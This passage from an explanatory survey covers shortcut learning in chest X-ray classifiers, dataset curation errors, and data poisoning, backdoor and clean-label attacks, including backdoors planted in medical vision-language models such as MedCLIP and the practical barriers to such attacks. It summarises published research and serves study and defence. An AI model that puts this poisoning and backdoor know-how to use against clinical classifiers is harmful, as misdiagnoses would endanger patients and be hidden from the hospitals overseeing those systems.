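Performance also fell when the researchers matched the diagnosis to age, body mass, race, insurance or marital status. Pacemakers were the exception, but only 9% of the Michigan patients had one, so the estimate is too imprecise to show that pacemakers are harmless.

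Hospital data is unlikely to contain anything close to a perfect match between sex and disease by accident. The experiment shows that networks can use these attributes, but it does not measure how much they do so in ordinary training. Age is also a legitimate clue for many diseases. Alex DeGrave told the Allen School that a COVID-19 classifier might infer that a patient is elderly and therefore raise the probability of disease. The inference may be correct, but a doctor would expect the result to be based on the lungs.

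Newer models still encode patients' sex, age and race. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) examined six pretrained models that had learned from medical images and text. A small network could recover sex from every model's features with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.97, age with 0.77 to 0.84, and race with 0.67 to 0.80. Sourget and colleagues point out that this does not prove the models use the information for diagnosis. Diagnostic performance differed between age groups, but the gaps between sexes and races were mostly smaller.

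### Curation failures behind the signals

Labelling a hundred thousand X-rays by hand is expensive, so the makers of large collections often use software to extract diagnoses from radiologists' reports. Zech and colleagues did this for the Mount Sinai collection with a program trained on 405 hand-labelled reports. When they held out 122 of those reports for testing, the program identified 83% of the ones that mentioned pneumonia and correctly rejected 91% of the others. If those rates held across the collection, about one in six films labelled "pneumonia" should not have had that label. Hernias were too rare to train the program on, so they searched for the word "hernia", which would also match reports that ruled out a hernia.

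Labelling rules also differed between hospitals. The Mount Sinai program counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, while the NIH and Indiana labels followed stricter rules. Labelling therefore probably explains part of the large difference in pneumonia rates, and each hospital's marks predicted which rule had been applied.

Radiologists also write reports to answer a different question from the developer's. A radiologist who checks a drained lung will still mention the pneumothorax, so the software labels the film as positive. Radiologists also often leave out findings that do not affect the patient's care. In MURA, a collection of bone and joint X-rays, the label "abnormal" captured 92% of fractures but only 60% of cases of degenerative joint disease, according to Oakden-Rayner and colleagues.

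Merging images from different sources can introduce further spurious signals, as it did in the COVID-19 collections. The PubMedCLIP classifier that relied on text annotations was also trained on X-rays from NIH and GitHub. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution supply both positive and negative X-rays. Each hospital's marks would then appear with both labels, but they could still predict the disease if its rate differed between hospitals.

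Missing records make such problems hard to detect. The data that the researchers first analysed did not include the manufacturers of Mount Sinai's scanners, though nobody there had hidden this information. The Indiana collection had no patient identifiers, which developers need to keep one patient's films from appearing in both the training and test sets.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) checked two popular image collections and found errors in both. The NIH data included incorrect ages and a plain grey image. PadChest, one of the Spanish collections that DeGrave and colleagues used, contained duplicate images, patients with conflicting entries for sex, and an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung disease. Duplicates can inflate a test score if a network memorises one copy in training and is then tested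 on the other. Wrong ages and sexes make it harder to tell whether a classifier fails for particular groups.

*A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes a free program that summarises a collection and selects suspicious films for a person to review. It can help find known problems such as unusual positioning and text annotations, but a developer still has to check whether these problems predict the label.

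### Foundation models in 2025 and 2026

Medical foundation models learn from far more images than the networks of 2018 and 2019, and many also learn from radiologists' reports. In Palepu and Beam's experiment, training on reports made a network less dependent on stamped symbols. Drains are a harder case because radiologists may well mention them in their reports.

Sourget and colleagues tested their six models without training them further. For each film, they compared the model's response to a phrase for pneumothorax with its response to a phrase for no findings. They measured performance with an adjusted area under the precision-recall curve, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Five models scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher on films with drains. The paper's abstract reports a gap for all six, but its results show none for CXR-CLIP. That model detected pneumothorax no better than chance on another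 collection, so its lack of a gap is not evidence of robustness.

The August 2026 study by Pedersen and colleagues seems to show a much smaller problem in MedCLIP, one of those six models. They kept its image encoder fixed and trained simple classifiers on the features from 17 points inside it. The classifier at the last point had an AUROC of 0.840 on films with drains and 0.812 on films without, a gap of 0.028, compared with 0.17 in the 2019 audit.

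The two gaps probably do not measure the same thing, because an AUROC depends on which negative films the researchers use. Pedersen and colleagues count negative films with and without drains separately, which suggests that they compared films with drains only with each other. Under that design, even a classifier that detects nothing except drains would show no gap:

| Study | Negative films in the comparison | Score of a pure drain detector, with drains | Score of a pure drain detector, without drains |
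|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | All | Near 1, if few negatives have drains | Just under 0.5 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | Without drains | 1 | 0.5 |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Same drain status as the positives | 0.5 | 0.5 |

MedCLIP's classifier scored above 0.8 in both groups, so it clearly does more than detect drains. But the small gap between the groups cannot show that the classifier ignores drains, and it does not overturn the earlier studies.

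The drain labels weaken the comparison further. People had labelled drains only in the pneumothorax films, so Pedersen and colleagues used a network's labels for the rest. They examined five of those films and found that three labelled "no drain" did contain one. Five films are too few to estimate an error rate. The network labelled 46% of the test films without pneumothorax as having drains, which seems high, so it may also label drains where there are none. Errors in either direction mix the two groups and can hide a real difference between them.

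The share of pneumothorax films that show a drain is uncertain. Pedersen and colleagues' counts for the NIH test set imply that 63% of its pneumothorax films show one, compared with the 80% reported in 2019. The two teams may have used different films or defined drains differently.

The MedCLIP classifiers were also poorly calibrated. They were overconfident about pneumothorax in the NIH films, though slightly less so when a drain was present. Sourget and colleagues found that all six of their models were miscalibrated, and that three of them gave nearly every film a probability close to 0.5.

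The PadChest results resemble those from Mount Sinai and NIH in 2018. The PadChest films came from one Spanish hospital with two makes of scanner. Philips machines took 88% of the training films that showed a pneumothorax but only half of the others. The MedCLIP classifier's overall AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.875, higher than its score on films from either scanner alone (0.801 for Philips and 0.852 for the other make). A classifier that recognised only the scanner would have an AUROC of about 0.73 on the test films. MedCLIP may therefore have raised its overall score by recognising the scanner, but the evidence is weak because only four of the test films from the second make showed a pneumothorax.

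PadChest at least records the make of scanner. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual medical audit divides patients by recorded attributes, so it cannot find failures caused by unrecorded image properties.

*Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models which combine images and text can fail on particular findings despite good average accuracy. Because labels extracted from radiology reports are unreliable, the researchers repeated their main test on a collection in which a radiologist had outlined every pneumothorax. These outlines confirm that the collapsed lung is visible on the film, but someone still has to record whether there is a drain beside it.

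## Data poisoning, or signals planted on purpose

Chest drains and scanner marks became spurious signals by accident. In data poisoning, an attacker plants such a signal deliberately by changing the data that the model learns from. The developer's own training run then builds the fault into the model's weights. An adversarial example, by contrast, is an image that an attacker perturbs at the time of use to fool a model that is already trained.

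### Goals, access and knowledge

Security researchers describe an attacker by what the attacker wants, knows and can alter. This description is called the threat model, and an attack's success rate means little without it.

*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) distinguishes attackers who want to lower a model's accuracy in general from those who want it to fail only in particular cases. An attacker may be able to alter images, labels or both. The share of the training set that is altered, usually small, is called the poisoning rate. A white-box attacker also knows the model's design and how the developer will train it, while a black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and may have to prepare the attack on a substitute model.

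Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, assume an attacker who wants the classifier to give a particular test image a particular wrong label. The attacker can alter 1% of the training images, with changes too faint to see, but cannot change the labels. The attacker also knows the clean training set, the network's design, the training procedure and the test image. Xu and colleagues chose assumptions that favour the attacker because they wanted to measure the strongest possible threat. They note that attacks prepared on substitute models do much worse.

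A two-level formula describes the attacker's problem:

$$\min_{D_p}\; L_{\text{adv}}(\theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x_i, y_i)\, \in\, D_c \cup D_p} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

$D_c$ is the clean part of the training set, $D_p$ is the poisoned part, and $n$ is the total number of images. The right-hand side is ordinary empirical risk minimisation, which produces the weights $\theta^*$. $L_{\text{adv}}$, on the left, measures how far the resulting model is from what the attacker wants. The attacker chooses the poisoned images so that a developer who trains on the whole set in the usual way ends up with the model the attacker wants.

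Different goals give different versions of $L_{\text{adv}}$:

| Type of poisoning | $L_{\text{adv}}$ is small when the trained model |
|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | makes many mistakes on ordinary images |
| Targeted | gives one chosen image the attacker's label |
| Backdoor | gives the attacker's label to images with the trigger and classifies other images correctly |

In label flipping, the attacker changes labels and leaves the images alone. Clean-label poisoning involves slight changes to images whose labels still look correct to a person. An attacker can use either method for more than one goal.

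Attackers can rarely solve the formula exactly, because testing each set of poisoned images would require training a network on it. They use approximations, such as assuming that most of the victim's network will stay fixed. An attack can therefore work well in an experiment that matches its assumptions and poorly elsewhere.

### Lowering accuracy in general

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) gave an early demonstration of indiscriminate poisoning in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine separates two categories with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The researchers trained one on 100 images of two handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, and added a single harmful image to the training data. In their example runs, the error rate rose from 2–5% to 15–20%.

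Biggio and colleagues made the harmful image by giving an ordinary digit the wrong label, then adjusting its pixels to raise the error further. The result looked like a blend of the two digits. The wrong label alone did much less damage. However, the training set was so small that one image made up about 1% of it. The researchers also assumed that the attacker knows all the training data, which they call generally unrealistic.

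Label flipping needs no change to the pixels. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) describes an attack by Xiao and Eckert that searches for the labels whose reversal would most harm a support vector machine. Random flips are weaker. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) gave random wrong labels to 20% of 8,000 training images of handwritten digits. Logistic regression, which adds up weighted pixel values, lost 7 percentage points of accuracy. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, lost less than 1 point.

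Randomly flipped labels do limited damage because the errors are spread across all the wrong categories. With ten digits and a fifth of the labels wrong, about 80% of the pictures of a 7 are still labelled "7", while each wrong digit gets about 2%, so a classifier that followed Bayes' rule would still answer "7". Carefully chosen alterations can do more damage. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2017 study by Steinhardt and colleagues in which altering 3% of the training set reduced test accuracy by 11%, even with strong defences.

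A developer with a clean test set can notice this kind of attack because accuracy falls. Sometimes the owner of the images carries out the attack, perturbing them into unlearnable examples so that nobody can train a useful model on them without permission.

### Backdoors

A backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) introduced backdoors for neural networks, using a system that finds and classifies US traffic signs. They added copies of training images with a small mark on the sign, and labelled the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. For each of three different marks, the network trained on these images classified more than 90% of marked stop signs as speed-limit signs.

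Average accuracy on unmarked signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for a network without a backdoor, but with one of the marks, accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The researchers also stuck a paper note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

The trigger works as a watermark does. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 X-rays, half of them from patients with a disease. An attacker puts a mark on 100 of the diseased films and changes their labels to "healthy", for a poisoning rate of 1%:

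| | Label "diseased" | Label "healthy" |
|---|---|---|
| Mark | 0 | 100 |
| No mark | 4,900 | 5,000 |

In this collection, every marked film is labelled "healthy", whatever the lungs look like. A missing mark changes the odds of disease only from 1 to 0.98. A classifier that followed Bayes' rule would therefore call every marked film healthy and treat unmarked films almost exactly as before. The source tag on horse pictures had the same one-sided effect.

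A backdoor is more dangerous than an accidental signal because an attacker chooses the mark and where to put it. The attacker can pick a pattern that never appears in ordinary images, so an ordinary test set cannot reveal the problem. The attacker can also put the mark on images whose content contradicts their new label. A tagged photo of a horse still shows a horse, so a network can learn to recognise the animal instead of the tag. But when marked X-rays of diseased lungs are labelled "healthy", the network can fit those labels only by learning the mark or memorising the individual films.

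Gu and colleagues found traces of this inside their network, where some groups of neurons became active only when the image contained the trigger. They assumed that the attacker trains the network for a customer or publishes it for others to download, which gives the attacker more power than someone who can only poison the data.

Khan and Abusaqer tested backdoors that needed only altered training data. They used small grey pictures of digits and of clothing, three kinds of classifier, and poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%. Attack success is the share of marked test images from other categories to which the classifier gives the attacker's label. These are the results at 5%:

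| Pictures | Classifier | Accuracy on clean images, no poisoning | Accuracy on clean images, 5% poisoning | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Logistic regression | 90.1% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| Digits | Support vector machine | 84.0% | 83.3% | 99.6% |
| Digits | Random forest | 94.8% | 94.8% | 100% |
| Clothing | Logistic regression | 83.0% | 82.3% | 96.7% |
| Clothing | Support vector machine | 76.7% | 76.2% | 99.3% |
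| Clothing | Random forest | 84.6% | 84.6% | 99.2% |

The attack success rate was at least 96.7% in all 18 combinations of picture type, classifier and poisoning rate. The largest loss of clean accuracy was 3.3 percentage points, for the support vector machine on clothing pictures at a poisoning rate of 20%.

The pictures in the experiment measured 28 by 28 pixels, the mark always appeared in the same place, and none of the classifiers was a deep neural network. Even logistic regression learned the backdoor, so a model needs very little capacity to learn one. The experiment does not show how reliably a large network would learn a backdoor from varied photographs. Much of the other evidence also comes from standard test collections. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) attributes the popularity of image classification in backdoor research partly to such benchmarks,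 which make results easy to reproduce.

### Steering one image while every label stays correct

Anyone who checks the training images can see that a marked stop sign labeled "speed limit" has the wrong label. Shafahi and colleagues showed that an attacker can avoid this problem when the goal is to change the classifier's answer for a single image.

Feature collision exploits the way developers reuse a pretrained model by training a new final layer on top of it. Suppose an attacker wants the classifier to label a particular photograph of a fish "dog" without altering that photograph. They take a picture of a dog and change it so slightly that it still looks like the same dog, but the pretrained model's features for it nearly match those of the fish. Anyone who labels the altered picture will correctly write "dog". When the developer trains the new final layer, it has to put the altered picture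 on the dog side of its boundary. The fish usually ends up on that side too, because its features are almost the same.

The attack succeeded in all 1,099 trials, each with a different target and one altered picture among 1,801 training images. The median confidence in the wrong answer was 99.6%, and accuracy on other images fell by an average of 0.2% from its original 99.5%. The researchers caution that a 100% success rate is not generally possible. The new layer had 2,048 weights, more than the number of training images, so it could fit every image exactly, including the altered one.

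Retraining all the layers makes the attack much harder. The early layers can then change so that the altered dog's features move back among those of other dogs, away from the target's. With about 50 altered pictures and a stronger version of the method, the attack succeeded at most 60% of the time.

Later attacks do better against networks trained from scratch, but the results vary greatly between targets. Xu and colleagues altered 1% of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories. They tried to get each of 100 test pictures of aeroplanes classified as each of the nine wrong categories, making 900 attacks. The average success rate was 78.9%. About 59% of the attacks worked in all eight repetitions, while 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

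To explain the spread, they measured how often unpoisoned networks classified each picture correctly throughout training. Attacks succeeded 47.3% of the time on the 50 aeroplanes classified correctly most often, compared with 93.8% on the 50 classified correctly least often. Some of the easy targets were pictures that an unpoisoned network already got wrong. Across all ten categories, it already assigned the attacker's label in 1,135 of 9,000 combinations of picture and label, and the researchers excluded these cases from at least part of their analysis.

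Success also falls as the attacker alters fewer images. For pictures of dogs, which are generally easy targets, the results were:

| Poisoning rate | Altered images | Success on steady pictures | Success on unsteady pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 500 | 96.3% | 98.8% |
| 0.5% | 250 | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| 0.25% | 125 | 58.8% | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 26.3% | 66.2% |

Which column matters depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who will accept any error can choose an unsteady picture, but one who wants a face recognition system to misidentify a particular person has to work with whatever picture of that person the system receives.

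### Medical images

In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, Tamang (2026) planted backdoors in a small neural network that detects pneumonia. The training set had 4,708 chest X-rays, so a poisoning rate of 1% meant altering about 47 of them. Tamang repeated the attack on CIFAR-10 for comparison. Each figure is the average of five runs.

| Poisoning rate | Attack success, X-rays | Clean accuracy, X-rays | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy, CIFAR-10 |
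|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 86.6% | 3.9% | 77.9% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 86.9% | 91.7% | 76.8% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 86.2% | 96.5% | 76.2% |
| 10% | 100% | 75.6% | 97.2% | 76.2% |

The first row shows how often the mark produced the attacker's label in a network without a backdoor. At 1% poisoning, the backdoor in the X-ray network worked almost every time without lowering clean accuracy. At 10%, clean accuracy fell by 11 points on average and varied widely between runs, so poisoning too much of the data might expose the attack. The X-rays were only 28 by 28 pixels, far smaller than the ones radiologists read, and the network was trained without the random crops and rotations that many developers use.

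For skin images, Tamang cites an attack that Feng and colleagues published in 2022. They tested it on classifying skin lesions, outlining kidney tumours and finding flaws in endoscopy images, and measured whether it could get past existing defences. *StealthMark* (2026) lists further backdoor studies on chest X-rays with several possible diagnoses, medical models that combine images with text, and programs that outline organs or tumours.

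Attacks that work on one kind of medical model can do badly on another. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) compared four attacks on four medical foundation models, two for chest X-rays and two for tissue slides. Developers often adapt such a model by prompt learning, which leaves the model unchanged and adjusts only the prompt, a short list of numbers that the model takes as input along with each category's name. The prompts in this study were trained on 32 images per category, with a poisoning rate of 5%. The table shows the range of attack success over three collections and two models in each column.

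| Attack | Chest X-rays | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 28–100% | 15–76% |
| WaNet | 27–60% | 19–59% |
| FIBA (Feng and colleagues' method) | 29–73% | 17–62% |
| BAPLe | 99–100% | 82–98% |

The three older attacks use a trigger that the attacker fixes in advance, and their results were erratic. BAPLe adjusts the trigger and the prompt together and was far more reliable. It also raised clean accuracy or kept it within about 3 points of the unpoisoned level, except for the model MedCLIP on the X-ray collection MIMIC, where accuracy fell from 58.5% to 47.2%.

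BAPLe's success is weaker evidence about data poisoning than it appears, because its attacker must control how the prompt is trained. Khan and colleagues imagine a dishonest company that adapts models for hospitals, or someone who publishes a ready-made prompt online. A technician who could only secretly add images to a hospital's training set would be more like the attackers in the older attacks.

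A poisoned prompt can also harm models other than the one the attacker made it for. Prompts and triggers prepared on MedCLIP stayed almost fully effective on BioMedCLIP, another X-ray model in the study, although those prepared on BioMedCLIP were much weaker on MedCLIP. A hospital that copies a prompt from another institution could therefore copy its backdoor too. In most of the tests, cleaning the prompt only partly removed the backdoor.

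All these experiments took place in laboratories. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) draws on 41 security studies to construct eight attack scenarios for health care systems, including one on a pneumonia classifier. It describes them as projections, "not documented incidents". Its main precedent for an attack through a supplier did not involve a medical classifier. It was SolarWinds, in which attackers tampered with a company's software updates.

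This section therefore has no documented case of anyone poisoning a clinical image classifier in use. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because Abtahi and colleagues did not set out to count incidents, and a hospital could mistake a backdoor's errors for ordinary ones. They estimate that detection would commonly take 6 to 12 months, but that figure is based on expert judgement.

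### Is poisoning a practical threat?

Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, mention a survey in which industry practitioners ranked poisoning as their greatest concern among attacks on machine learning. Concern does not establish that an attack would work outside the laboratory. For a backdoor to cause harm, four things have to be true:

1. The attacker can get altered images or labels into the training data.
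2. The alterations survive curation.
3. The backdoor survives the way the victim trains the model.
4. An image with the trigger reaches the finished classifier.

#### Access to the data

Attackers can most easily tamper with training data when developers collect pictures from the web. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker could put altered pictures online and wait for a program to collect them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (2024), Carlini and colleagues argue that large collections can be poisoned too. Their makers often distribute lists of links instead of the pictures themselves, so whoever controls a web address can change the picture after the makers have checked it.

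Hospital data are harder for an outsider to reach, but many insiders handle them. Abtahi and colleagues list radiology technicians, pathology staff, data analysts and research coordinators. Some public medical collections, such as the GitHub collection of COVID-19 X-rays, also accept material from outside.

An attacker may not need many images. Abtahi and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that 100 to 500 altered examples are enough, however large the training set is. They reason that a model sees each example once per pass through the data, so 250 examples produce 750 to 1,250 exposures over three to five passes.

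Bayes' rule supports this for a trigger that ordinary images never contain. In the hospital example, every marked film would still have the label "healthy" if the training set had a million more clean films. But most of the evidence for image networks comes from standard photograph collections, and only some from medical ones. The results for dogs don't show whether the number or the share of poisoned images matters, because the training set stayed the same size and both fell together.

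#### Survival of curation

Accidental errors suggest that many deliberate alterations would also go unnoticed. The team that built PadChest missed the skull X-ray, and the team that built PASCAL VOC missed the source tags. Careful teams like these could also miss a few dozen marked films.

Altered labels are easier to catch, because a radiologist who looks at a film of severe pneumonia labelled "healthy" can see that something is wrong. In collections where software takes the labels from written reports, an attacker would also have to change the report or the extracted label. Clean-label poisoning avoids this difficulty by leaving the labels correct, and Wang and Luan judge most defences applied during training to be largely ineffective against it.

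Automatic checks have a mixed record. In Tamang's study, a detector found more than 99% of the altered X-rays at every poisoning rate. But it found none of the altered CIFAR-10 pictures at a 10% poisoning rate, even though that backdoor worked 97% of the time.

#### Survival of the victim's training

Many attacks weaken when the victim trains in a way the attacker did not expect. Schwarzschild and colleagues compared poisoning and backdoor attacks under the same conditions. They found the attacks highly sensitive to the test setup and concluded that existing methods may not generalise to realistic settings.

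The choice of network is one such condition. Xu and colleagues repeated their best attack on the VGG-13 network. It still succeeded every time against the least steady pictures, but only 9% of the time for one wrong label and 22% for another against the steadiest.

Further training weakens a backdoor but may not remove it. Gu and colleagues took a US traffic sign network whose backdoor caused random errors, and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of unmarked signs correctly and 61.6% of marked ones. For a network without a backdoor, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%, so the backdoor caused most of the drop in accuracy on marked signs. Wang, Li and Wong (2026), in *DSA*, reported that further training on clean images often removes existing backdoors, while a newer kind mostly persists.

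An attacker who supplies the model itself avoids much of this uncertainty. They can check that the backdoor works before publishing the model, and the victim may change only a final layer or a prompt. The strongest results on medical foundation models come from this setting.

#### A chance to present the trigger

Anyone can put a sticker on a road sign or upload a marked picture to a website. The photograph of the marked stop sign shows that a physical trigger can work, but it is only one photograph, and the researchers did not test a moving car.

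To use a backdoor in a hospital, someone would have to put the trigger on a patient's scan. A person with that much access could cause harm without a backdoor, by swapping the scan for another patient's or changing the written report. But a backdoor would help conceal the attack, since the wrong answer would look like the classifier's own mistake.

Targeted poisoning needs no trigger, but the attacker has to know the target image in advance. An attacker could plausibly know a photograph already in circulation, but not an X-ray of a future patient, which does not exist when the developer trains the classifier. A similar X-ray of the same patient might be enough, but the experiments by Shafahi and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues used the exact image.

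Abtahi and colleagues suggest that a feature of the patients themselves could act as the trigger, so nobody would have to alter the scans of later patients. In their scenario, 250 to 300 altered films among a million make a classifier miss pneumonia in one demographic group.

The small number of films makes this scenario doubtful. Suppose the million films include 10,000 of pneumonia in patients from that group. If an attacker adds 250 more and labels them "healthy", about 2.4% of the group's pneumonia films have the wrong label. A classifier that followed Bayes' rule would lower its probability of pneumonia in a clear case from nearly 100% to about 98%, and would still report the disease. The same 250 films could be enough if they carried a mark that no ordinary film contains, but then somebody would have to put that mark on each patient's scan.

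## Small changes to the pixels of training images

An attacker can alter every pixel of an image so slightly that the image looks the same, whereas a careful viewer could notice a localized mark such as a stamp on an X-ray. If the attacker perturbs an image given to a trained model, the result is an adversarial example, which misleads the model on that one image. Perturbing training images instead changes the weights the model learns, so it can later misclassify unaltered images.

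Many of the experiments use a limit of 8/255, so no pixel value changes by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Researchers generally treat changes of that size as imperceptible.

### Training on adversarial examples

Networks may be vulnerable to adversarial examples because they rely on faint patterns that really do predict the category. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested this idea. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. If the label $y$ is +1 or −1, a feature is useful when it tends to agree with the label:

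$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if that remains true when an adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation $\delta$ for every image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

A non-robust feature is correlated with an image's label, but a faint perturbation can reverse the correlation. A slight texture that happens to be more common in pictures of dogs may be non-robust. A dog's ears are a robust feature because a faint perturbation cannot remove them.

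To find out whether such features exist in ordinary photographs, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in the following way:

1. They trained an ordinary network on a standard collection such as CIFAR-10.
2. They took each training picture, say of a dog, and chose a new category for it, say "cat".
3. They perturbed the picture faintly until the network classified it as a cat.
4. They changed its label to "cat".

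The researchers chose the new categories at random in one version of the set and by a fixed rule in the other, such as labeling every dog a "cat". To a person, nearly all the labels in the new set look wrong. The researchers then trained a fresh network on it and tested that network on ordinary pictures with correct labels. The second collection in the table is a version of ImageNet with fewer categories.

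| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, new label chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-rule result is the most striking, because a network that had learned the visible shapes would label every ordinary dog a cat and score 0%. The network must have learned a good deal from the perturbations, and the same faint patterns must occur in unaltered pictures of cats.

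These patterns also predict the label in ordinary test images, so they are not spurious as long as the images are unaltered. They become unreliable once a person or software changes the fine detail. Ordinary training learns them like any other predictive signal. Ilyas and colleagues add that an explanation faithful to such a network cannot be fully meaningful to people, because the network relies partly on patterns that mean nothing to them.

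The idea also explains why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another, because both have probably learned similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a relabelled set made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that set.

One of several objections came from Gabriel Goh, who found that a little visible information leaks into the set with random labels, so a network could get a small part of its accuracy without non-robust features. This leak does not explain the result for the fixed rule, where the visible features point to the wrong category.

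Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary pictures. Some adversarial examples must therefore result from accidents of one model's weights instead of patterns in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs". Ilyas and colleagues accept that they exist, so the title of their paper is too strong. The table still shows that many perturbations contain real, predictive features.

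A further objection concerns a companion experiment in which Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features. They adjusted unrelated pictures until an attack-resistant network had nearly the same internal response to them as to the original images. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some resistance to adversarial examples. In the 2026 paper, however, the method gave little protection against perturbations of up to 8/255, with accuracy under attack of only 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for a network trained specifically to resist attacks.

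### Unlearnable examples

If faint patterns can teach a network something useful, they can also teach it something useless. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to let people post photographs online without contributing to face recognition systems. Their method perturbs the photographs before publication so that a network trained on them fails on ordinary ones. The perturbations solve this problem:

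$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the perturbation of image $i$, $\epsilon$ is the limit on its size, and the other symbols mean the same as in empirical risk minimisation. Huang and colleagues look for the $\delta$ that lowers the loss, whereas someone making an adversarial example looks for the one that raises it. They train a network for a few steps, adjust the perturbations to reduce its loss, and repeat until the network makes almost no errors.

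When someone else trains a classifier on these images, it quickly learns to use the perturbations to assign the correct label a probability close to 1. The gradient of the loss is then small, so the classifier learns little about the object itself. The perturbations are designed to cause this effect, which is known as gradient starvation.

Huang and colleagues either computed a separate perturbation for each picture or used one perturbation for a whole category. These are their results for ResNet-18 on unaltered test pictures:

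| Pictures | Perturbation | Accuracy, clean training pictures | Accuracy, perturbed training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | One per picture | 94.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | One per category | 95.0% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet, 100 categories | One per picture | 60.4% | 12.2% |
| ImageNet, 100 categories | One per category | 76.5% | 2.7% |

The two ImageNet baselines differ because the researchers used only a fifth of the images for the slower method. Perturbations computed with ResNet-18 also worked against three other network architectures.

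Protection is much weaker when other people's pictures are clean. With 80% of CIFAR-10 perturbed, the network reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% when it trained on the clean 20% alone. The perturbed pictures added little, but the developer still got a working classifier. A backdoor can work at a poisoning rate of 1%, whereas this method needs to perturb nearly all the pictures in a category.

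In face recognition, though, one person can be a whole category. Huang and colleagues perturbed the training photographs of 50 people out of 10,575. The network recognised those 50 people in only 16% of new photographs of them, compared with 86% for everyone else. It could still judge fairly well whether two clean photographs showed the same person from the 50, because it had learned to compare faces from the other people's photographs. A system that matches a new photograph against a clean passport picture would therefore probably still work.

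### Why the patterns act as shortcuts

A set of patterns is linearly separable if a classifier can tell the categories apart by adding up weighted pixel values. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, tested whether the perturbations from four published methods, one of them in two versions, were linearly separable. They removed the photographs, gave each perturbation the label of its photograph, and fitted a linear model to each of the five sets. The model classified every perturbation correctly in four sets and 91.5% of them in the fifth. The same kind of model classified only 49.9% of the CIFAR-10 photographs themselves correctly.

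A model can easily detect a change that is invisible to people. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose a category's pattern raises a random half of them by 8/255 and lowers the rest by the same amount. A linear model can add the raised values and subtract the lowered ones, and the pattern changes this total by $3{,}072 \times 8/255 \approx 96$. If ordinary pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, the total varies between unperturbed pictures by only about $0.25 \times \sqrt{3{,}072} \approx 14$. The pattern's effect on the total is about seven times this variation, which makes it the kind of signal that simplicity bias favours.

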